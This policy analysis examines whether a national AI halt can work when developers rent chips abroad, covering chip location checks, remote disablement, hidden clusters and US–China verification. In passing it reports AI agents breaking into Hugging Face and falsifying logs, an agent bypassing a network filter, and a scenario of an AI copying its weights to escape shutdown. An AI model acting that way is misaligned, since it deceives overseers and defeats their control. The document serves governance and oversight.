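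If Malaysia shut down a Chinese company's cluster at Washington's request, it would appear to be taking sides. Malaysia says it is neutral on unilateral sanctions, and the United States and China were both among its largest investors in 2026, with about 60 billion and 38 billion ringgit respectively. A request from Beijing would be easier to grant, because Malaysia would be helping China police a Chinese company and the United States would have little reason to object. A joint request from both governments would be the easiest to grant.

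If the government had an exact address and the landlord cooperated, it could plausibly have the racks off within a day. If the landlord refused and demanded a legal order, the government might need weeks to find one that would hold up in court.

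## Locating and disabling chips by technical means

Malaysian officials would need the address of a cluster in Johor before they could shut it down. Some engineers want chips whose location can be verified, and others want a way to turn chips off remotely. Nvidia already offers software that handles part of location verification, but nobody has publicly shown a working prototype of a remote off switch for AI chips.

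### Timing a reply

To check a chip's location, a server at a known address sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Mainland China is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point, so the chip can't be there. A reply from Shanghai, 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

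A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables take detours, and signing takes time, so the chip always looks farther away than it is. A 40-millisecond reply could come from Shanghai or from a data centre in Johor with a bad connection.

The check is also too coarse to show which country's police have jurisdiction. Even a reply within 1 millisecond only shows that the chip is within 150 km of Singapore, an area that includes Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia.

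The method needs a key that nobody can copy out of the chip, servers that the inspectors trust, and a network connection. Without that connection, it provides no information while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is likely to move it. The cost is small: Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and even $12.5 million is about the price of 180 Blackwell chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the same earlier study for a total below $1 million over several years.

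Researchers disagree about how soon the method will be reliable. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated two to four years and thought existing chips were probably not secure enough. They were considering governments trying to cheat on a treaty, which have far more resources than the smugglers Avellar and Grunewald had in mind. Ansari rates software checks as "near-term" but thinks strongly tamper-resistant hardware still requires research.

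A timing check can't show who is using a chip or what for. The chips that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass because they are at their declared location.

### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips' power use, temperature and errors. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software would also estimate the chips' location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can.

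The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Nvidia says it works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only those two newer generations support its signed checks of a chip's identity and settings. Operators can use it to count their H100s, but an outsider has less assurance that the count is genuine.

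On 30 November 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the location data would be available for BIS audits and that Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The requirement should cover Aolani but not Oracle, which is American.

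Fleet Intelligence monitored just over 100,000 chips at the time. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would have only about 1% of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia had not said how it would punish a neocloud that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Companies that want more chips still have good reason to agree. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval.

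A smuggler would not run the reporting software, so the useful warning is a chip that stops reporting. Chips also stop reporting when they break, but that doesn't happen often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate a cluster of 36,000 chips would lose about three a week, so a whole rack of 72 disappearing overnight would stand out. Somebody would then have to visit, because a stolen rack and one that the operator has disconnected both stop reporting.

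### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, that version would have given companies six months to add location checks to export-controlled chips and required exporters to report diversion or tampering to BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

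Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The requirement was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Because the wording allows inventory monitoring, a chipmaker might be able to comply without timing checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that is harder to argue now that Nvidia requires tracking of some customers.

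The Act would not require an off-switch, but the 2025 version directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study other security mechanisms and require them later "if appropriate", which might lead to one.

### Asking for the chip back

The simplest alternative to timing is to ask owners to present their chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a cluster's chips had gone to China, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need training to recognize fakes.

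Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them only medium because an owner could use AI to fake the video. They give a low rating to tracing export paperwork because people can forge documents.

### Commands and expiring licences

Nvidia's location-tracking software only monitors chips. If it showed that a rack was in Shanghai, Nvidia could not switch the rack off, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

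There are two main ways to add that ability. With remote disablement, an authority sends the chip a command to stop. With an expiring licence, the chip runs only while it holds a valid digital permit, which the authority has to keep renewing. If the chip is disconnected from the network, a stop command can't reach it, but an expiring licence will still stop it when the permit runs out.

The shorter the licence, the faster it could enforce a halt. If each licence lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the last after 30. Daily licences would stop every chip within a day, but a day's failure at the licensing office would then also shut down every chip, including those in hospitals and banks.

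One design that Ansari reviews puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and blocks a piece of logic the chip needs when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, a chip with an expired permit drops to 1% of its normal speed. A training run that would normally take ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster 102 days would then take about 28 years.

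Ansari rates the main proposals "near-term" if they need engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if they are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build them.

| Mechanism | Stage in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Licences built on chips' existing commercial security | Near-term |
| Licences that could withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
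| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that metering and similar on-chip functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the functions would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. That is too late for a halt in the next few years, but a government that wants them in the 2030s would have to start soon.

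### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia argues that an off-switch would give hackers a way into its chips. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it said in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

Several of the proposals use published designs that anyone can inspect, and a permit doesn't have to give its issuer access to the customer's data. But even with a published design, anyone who took over the licensing office, or made a bad enough mistake there, could stop a large part of the world's AI chips at once. Permits that last longer would leave more time to repair the damage but would also slow down a halt, and I don't think there is a way to avoid that tradeoff.

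Beijing objects to the possibility that someone else could disable its chips. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors and kill switches, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that customers install, so Chinese engineers can check what it collects, but not what is inside the chip. The change from optional to compulsory within a year won't have reassured anyone who suspected that monitoring would lead to further controls.

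No inspection would resolve Beijing's objection to an off-switch controlled by Washington, because Beijing's concern is that the switch would work. Ansari expects many countries that import chips to object for the same reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no power to shut down a country's reactors remotely.

The usual reply is to share control among several governments, but the voting rule would then decide who has the power. Any one government could shut down all the chips if renewals had to be unanimous, or prevent a shutdown if shutdowns had to be unanimous. A majority vote avoids both problems, but China would be unlikely to accept it if American allies held most of the votes. Nobody has worked out a detailed design.

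The hardware also has to resist tampering by an owner who can take it apart. Ansari thinks this protection need not be perfect. A company will comply if cheating costs more than the licence, and a state that could break the protection on one chip would find it impractical to do the same to thousands. Inspectors could check a sample of chips for tampering. A flaw in the design or the supply chain would be more serious because it could affect every chip at once.

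### Chips already installed

New functions would spread fairly quickly if sales keep growing. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, chips sold after a given date would make up 84% of the world's computing power after two years, so four years for wide deployment looks rather slow. But the old chips would keep working, including those in the racks now in Johor and all those smuggled into China so far.

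Scher and Thiergart suggest retrofitting some chips with a small secure processor, sealed with the chip in a case that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need access to every chip, so the Chinese government could do this in Shanghai but the US government could not.

Inspectors could also limit what installed chips can do by restricting their network connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 177 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, by the formula used earlier for ByteDance's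 cluster. Restricting connections this way needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to visit and then keep monitoring the cables. The method would suit a halt on training that let existing models run.

Without such limits, inspectors would have to infer from outside what the chips were doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but these results came from data centres where nobody was trying to fool the classifiers.

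### How small a cluster can hide

All of this applies to chips that somebody has already found. A private owner in China would struggle to hide a large cluster from Beijing, but a government could more easily hide its own cluster from foreign inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which they calculate would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so the chips could go into an existing building. Finding sites with more than 50,000 chips may be feasible. These thresholds are judgments rather than measured limits. Chips' energy efficiency also improves about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing power gets steadily easier to hide.

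| Method | What it can find | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | The buyer of a particular server, even a single one | Any number of chips after a false or untraced resale |
| Inventories and site visits | Missing or extra chips in a declared building | A cluster of any size in an undeclared building |
| Power records | Large loads that nobody can explain | About 250 H100s in a private factory; perhaps 5,000 at a state site |
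| Satellite images | New buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Perhaps 5,000 H100s in an existing building; more than 50,000 may be visible |
| Timing checks | The approximate location of a cooperating chip | Any number of chips that are offline or lack the function |

Satellite images are more useful for finding construction than for identifying AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish these from ordinary data centres, though cooling equipment may help. Power readings are also ambiguous, because those from a climate simulation can look much like those from a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would cause false alarms.

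Of the methods in the table, only sales records can trace a chip in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, as Gigabyte's did. These records are most complete early in the supply chain. Fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced AI chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and a few large distributors handle many of the later sales. After that, the chips can pass through many small resellers, and under American law Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know about it.

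Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because they worry that a developer could split one training run among many sites. Twenty hidden sites with 5,000 H100s each could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about three and a half months, even if the split made the run 30% slower. No single site would be large enough to attract much attention. But tracking new chips doesn't find the ones that have already disappeared, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is several times the 100,000 that such a project would need.

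People may be easier to find than the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could build a frontier system, interviewing staff, and protecting whistleblowers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected in smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A technician who reported a hidden cluster in China would take a considerable risk, and would get no reward if American courts could not reach any of the owner's money.

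## Whether a national halt is credible with compute abroad

Compute abroad can undermine a national halt's effectiveness, meaning whether it stops what the government wanted to stop, or its assurance, meaning whether a rival government has good reason to believe it worked. If Beijing ended every Chinese training run tonight, its halt would be effective, but Washington couldn't confirm this from outside and might carry on as before. Washington could also check the data centres in China and wrongly conclude that the halt had worked because it missed a run in Johor.

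Assurance matters most when each government will halt only if the other does. A government that only wants to stop a dangerous system of its own does not need the other to believe it has done so.

### The argument against a halt

The argument that compute abroad makes a halt pointless has three premises:

1. A halt fails if enough compute keeps running to do what the government wanted to prevent.
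2. The country's developers have that much compute beyond its domestic chokepoints.
3. Nobody else, whether developer, operator, host state or supplier, can or will stop that compute in time.

If all three are true, a national halt isn't credible. The first is close to a definition, so the dispute is about the other two, especially over how much compute is "enough" and how soon is "in time". The answers are very different for a government that wants to prevent new frontier training than for one that wants to stop a system already out of control.

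### New frontier training

A frontier training run needs a large cluster for weeks or months. Chinese developers have such clusters abroad, where they rent 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e. Most of the capacity that outsiders can trace is in three places in Johor. If each holds about 250,000 H100e, one of them could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 33 days, or a model needing five times as many operations in about five and a half months. Premise 2 is therefore true of China, but it is less clearly true of the United States, whose largest planned cluster abroad, Stargate UAE, may not be running yet.

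Premise 3 is much weaker because a training run takes so long. If Beijing fails to stop a run on the first night, it can try again the next day. Even the slowest likely route, a Malaysian legal order against an unwilling landlord, would probably take weeks, well short of five and a half months.

The exception is a run that has nearly finished. If the five-month run were 90% complete when the order came, it would need only another 16 days. Developers also save copies of a model during training, and could resume from one on another cluster. A government would therefore have to secure the saved copies as well as stop the chips.

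Offshore compute would defeat a national halt on training only if the developer, the operator and the host state all failed to act for months, or if nobody with the power to stop the run knew about it. That could happen, but it would require much more than the presence of chips in Malaysia.

Assurance is harder to get, and how hard depends on the kind of halt. If a data centre has to stop everything, inspectors can check that it is drawing almost no power. If it may keep serving customers but not train large models, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a record of all their computing, so an operator can show it had too few chip-hours left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could test the record by repeating some of the jobs.

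Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes about 200 million H100-hours, by the formula used for ByteDance's cluster. A site with the equivalent of 250,000 H100s provides about 2.2 billion hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 90% of those hours to rule out one such run. That may be possible in a cooperative data centre, but the inspectors also need a computer that both governments trust to repeat the jobs without leaking their contents, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

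### A system already out of control

An uncontrolled AI system might need only a few servers, and a government might have only hours to stop it. A single eight-chip server can run a model with 500 gigabytes of weights. At this scale, premise 2 is true of nearly every country, even one with no compute abroad, because some small server room at home will probably escape the first search. A system that can break into computers also need not stay on the chips that its own country's developers rent, and could use a German university's instead.

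Whether anyone can stop an AI agent in time depends mainly on where its model's weights are. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. An agent can break into another company's computers while the model that directs it keeps running on its developer's servers. In that case, the developer can stop the agent by shutting down the model, however many outside computers the agent has entered.

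Once an AI agent has copied its weights elsewhere, a national halt cannot be relied on to stop it, even if every data centre is inside the country. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second transfers 500 gigabytes in under seven minutes, and no arrangement between governments works that fast. A halt could still do some good by shutting down most of the chips the agent might use, since a copy on three servers can do less than one on 3,000.

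The argument therefore holds for an uncontrolled system that has spread, but compute abroad is only a small part of the reason. The better protection against this danger is to stop the weights from leaving the data centres that hold them. Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security and close monitoring at those sites. Their advice applies equally to data centres in Johor, Abu Dhabi and California.

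### Orders that follow the developer

A government can order a developer to stop without knowing where the developer's clusters are. The order covers every job the company runs, and its engineers know which jobs those are. This is the best reply to premise 3, and OpenAI provided a partial example in September 2026. It stopped a training run after an agent in that run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

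OpenAI defined the pause by model and activity, so the same instruction could cover a rented cluster in Texas and one in Abu Dhabi. This shows that a leading developer can decide to stop much of its work without anyone cutting the power. It is weaker evidence about a national halt, because OpenAI chose to pause and could choose when to resume. A company that thought its government was wrong, or expected its competitors to cheat, might comply much less readily.

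The pause also gave outsiders little assurance. OpenAI's customers may accept its word, but Beijing would want to inspect the clusters. At Stargate UAE, Washington and Abu Dhabi would have to make an exception for Chinese inspectors, because the UAE has agreed to cut AI ties with China.

### What Washington can see abroad

Compute abroad may make a Chinese halt easier for Washington to believe. American officials can't enter a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but for one in Johor they can ask Malaysia what is in the building, use Nvidia's location data or question an American operator.

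Tan writes that American intelligence agencies can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but Tan thinks they have the technical ability to do so. If ByteDance trained a model on Oracle's servers during a halt, the US government would have a fair chance of finding out.

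Between a fifth and a quarter of Chinese compute is abroad, and this may be the part that American officials could be most confident had halted. If the same chips were moved to Shanghai, China could enforce a halt more easily, but Americans would have a harder time verifying it.

American policy is now making this access less useful. Tan warned in May 2026 that Washington could use cloud controls only once, and that using them early would give up leverage for small gains. Six months later BIS issued its remote access rule, which may push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or operators that avoid American suppliers. On 20 November President Trump said the US government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that became policy and companies such as Oracle left Southeast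 Asia, Washington would lose the operators it can order most quickly, but it would also have less American compute abroad to deal with in a halt of its own.

### When several governments can stop the same cluster

Suppose that China and the United States both order a halt, and that ByteDance is using servers run by Oracle in Johor. Beijing can order ByteDance to stop, Washington can order Oracle to lock the account, and Malaysia can send someone to the building. Any one of them is enough. If Beijing's order had an 80% chance of working, Washington's 60% and Malaysia's 50%, and the three were independent, the job would survive only 4% of the time:

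(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

These percentages are invented, and the real chances aren't independent, because a shell company that hides ByteDance's name could defeat all three governments at once. But if the cluster is known, three governments with imperfect power to halt it are much more likely to succeed than one.

Overlap would also give Beijing and Washington independent ways to check each other's claims. Malaysia would be a better place for joint inspections than China or the United States, because neither government would have to let the other's inspectors into its most important sites. Inspectors could gain experience there before working at more sensitive sites.

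### How a halt could leak

An operator might refuse to cooperate with a halt. If ByteDance ended its jobs, Aolani might rent the chips to a developer from a country that hadn't joined, perhaps a company set up in Singapore by a former ByteDance team. This would be less likely if ByteDance kept paying rent or if Aolani's future chip supply were threatened, but neither would deter an operator that wanted to sell its machines and leave the business.

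The second problem is that a developer that trains abroad has a copy of its model's weights there, and if it orders that copy deleted, the deletion is hard to verify. A dishonest employee could keep a copy on a few hard drives, like those that four engineers carried to Malaysia in their suitcases. This would be a serious problem for a halt on operating models, but less of one for a halt on training, because the thief would still need a frontier-relevant cluster to improve the model much.

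The third is that developers could prepare. If Congress debated a halt for six months, American laboratories could spend that time leasing clusters in countries it would not cover. Chinese firms' rush to reserve chips in November 2026, before anyone knew what the new American rule would be, suggests how quickly companies would start. An order without notice would leave them less time, and one that covered a country's companies and citizens wherever they worked would make leasing abroad less useful, though some engineers might then change employers or even nationality.

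A halt might also change how developers build clusters, so today's figures are less reassuring than they look. Chinese developers have concentrated their rented chips in Johor because they have had little reason to scatter them. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating under a ban to be covert and spread over many sites. Inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres, which would take far more work than guarding three buildings.

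A halt would still be of some use. Twenty secret sites cost more than one open site, take longer to set up, and involve more employees who could report them. A training run spread across them would also be slower. A two-year halt that cheats could evade with a year of preparation would still cause some delay, but it would give much less assurance because each government would have to wonder whether the other had already prepared.

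### Four possible halts

The table assumes that each participating government has shut down every AI data centre it knows of on its territory. The second column shows what would still be running if nobody else acted. The totals come from different dates between the end of 2025 and late 2026, and the times are rough estimates.

| Who halts | Compute left running | Who could stop it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
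| China alone | 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e rented abroad, except where the owner or host acts. Up to 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips in China, by the median estimate. Almost all American compute, about 15 million H100e at home alone. | Chinese developers for the rented chips. Chinese inspectors for the smuggled ones. Only Washington for most of the rest. | Hours if developers obey. Days to find large hidden clusters, months for the smallest. No deadline for American compute. |
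| United States alone | Probably well under 1.5 million H100e used abroad at the end of 2025, plus 253,000 at Stargate UAE if its first phase is running. Most of the 4.6 million H100e that Chinese firms use. | American developers and cloud companies for American jobs, and for Chinese jobs on American-run servers. Beijing for the rest. | Minutes to hours for American companies. Weeks or longer for foreign operators. No deadline for compute in China. |
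| Both | The Chinese rentals, American clusters abroad and smuggled chips listed above, except the Chinese rentals inside the United States. Other countries' own computing. | Both countries' developers, then operators, then host states. | Hours if developers obey. A day to several weeks for a known cluster whose developer cheats. |
| Both, with Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE | At least 250,000 to 400,000 H100e of Chinese rentals, if none are in the United States. American clusters in allied countries. Smuggled chips in China. | Developers and operators, then host states such as Indonesia and Japan. | Hours for most. About a day for police to check known large sites in the three host states. Weeks or months for hidden ones. |

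If China halted alone, American developers would have more compute than ever relative to their main rivals. Beijing's failure to stop a few clusters in Johor would be a minor problem by comparison. China might still halt alone to stop a dangerous system of its own, and then the hours in the last column would matter much more than the American total.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November 2026 for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. An American halt would have the same weakness, because Chinese developers could carry on with several million H100e unless Beijing joined. Washington could cut off some of their rented chips through American operators, but it couldn't reach most of them.

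When both countries halt, compute abroad becomes the largest share of the compute still available, and it becomes crucial that developers comply. If ByteDance, Alibaba, OpenAI and the other large developers all do, most of those chips are left without the people most able to use them for frontier training. If one of them cheats, the other country's government has a good chance of finding a large cluster, but perhaps not a scattered one.

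Adding Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE removes a lot of compute from the second column. The estimate for the last row assumes that a quarter to a third of Chinese rentals are outside Southeast Asia, so the more Chinese firms rent in Indonesia and Thailand, the higher the true remainder. But the speed of a shutdown matters more than the amount of compute removed. If Malaysia had already agreed on whom to call, what evidence it needed and who would pay the landlord, it might lawfully shut down a suspected cluster in a day instead of weeks. In Abu Dhabi, the same kind of agreement could stop G42 from restarting idle chips with an open-weight model.

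The agreement can start without every country. New clusters relevant to frontier AI need many chips, and a country that suddenly began importing 100,000 chips would attract attention. The greater danger is a country that already has a large cluster and chooses to stay out, because export controls would not shut the cluster down.

### Pause proposals and third countries

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training runs above a set amount of computation anywhere in the world. The plan combines limits built into chips, a global register of chips and their users, and controls on production and exports. Officials would set the rules, block or punish violations, and audit the results, much as tax authorities write tax codes, withhold tax from wages and check returns.

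The global register would be very useful in these cases because it could track a rack from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia and record who was renting it, which neither Washington nor Kuala Lumpur can reliably do now. Automatic limits built into the chips would also work without on-site enforcement, but chips already installed would lack them.

Host states would have to join a global halt and write it into their own law before it could be enforced against their data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues give seizing illicit chips and fining data centres as examples of enforcement. In Johor, only Malaysian authorities could seize the chips, and they would need a law that made the chips or their use illegal. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they don't assume that the political will or the institutions already exist. Political will may be the harder part for a third country with billions of dollars invested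 in data centres.

The choice of threshold would also determine which countries had to act. Regulatory proposals often use a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster's capacity, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. Training Grok 4 took about fifty times as many operations as that training ceiling. At the utilization assumed for ByteDance's cluster, 10,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in about 17 days, and even the 758 H100s in BIS's remote access limit could reach it in about seven months. Enforcing a ceiling that low would require inspecting a great many modest sites in countries that have never hosted a frontier cluster.

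The capacity threshold is much less strict, and its effect depends on the numerical precision used to measure capacity. At 8-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second equals 50,000 H100s, so ByteDance's planned cluster of 82,000 H100e would exceed the threshold. At 16-bit precision, it equals about 100,000 H100s, and the cluster would fall below it. If a treaty didn't specify the precision, Malaysia and China could disagree in good faith about whether Malaysia had to act.

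Scher and Thiergart begin by asking how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. They propose using export controls to concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part. Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their mechanisms from that work, so the two proposals don't independently confirm each other.

Concentrating chips in fewer countries makes sense if the aim is a treaty that a few governments can negotiate quickly. But since Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, Chinese demand has filled data centres in Johor, and American companies have planned gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Export controls could slow this spread, but host states would want money, assured access to chips later, or a say in when the halt ended in return for giving up existing clusters. A proposal that treats them only as places where chips might leak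 gives them little reason to agree.

Physical inspections should probably come first. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for new hardware. Malaysia could invite the United States and China to do this at the three largest Johor sites while training there is still legal. The inspections would not stop any training, but they would give all three governments practice at working together before an emergency.

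### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage mentions chips, data centres or third countries, or commits anyone to stop a system.

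US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese model that got out of control in Johor would probably qualify, because Bessent's description depends on whose model it is, not where it runs. But EconoTimes reports that officials haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

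An unauthorized training run might not qualify for the channel. The experts VOA interviewed mostly expected it to deal with harm or unexpected behaviour. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an agent breaking into websites in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If a ByteDance team quietly trained a large model in Malaysia during a halt, it would not have caused an incident of this kind.

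Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. To reach compute abroad, those rules would have to cover foreign subsidiaries and perhaps the cloud companies they rent from. Otherwise Beijing could truthfully tell Washington that it had received no report of an incident in Johor.

The dialogue could take up compute abroad later. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent said future talks might cover responses to autonomous agents that nobody can control. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that the two governments placed the dialogue under their trade talks, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who have already held a first session. Bessent would know the subject because his department helped write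 the remote access rule. But Beijing calls that rule economic coercion, so He Lifeng might see a question about ByteDance's clusters as another demand in the trade dispute.

The November summit in Shenzhen added little that either side could verify. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

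Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU reports that he gave no details. The announcement was a change from September, when he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The guardrails could eventually include a joint halt, or a promise not to evade one through third countries, but nothing announced so far includes either.

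Because the channel is bilateral, Malaysia would not automatically receive an alert about a system running in Johor, although its officials are the ones who could cut the power. China or the United States would have to contact Malaysia separately.
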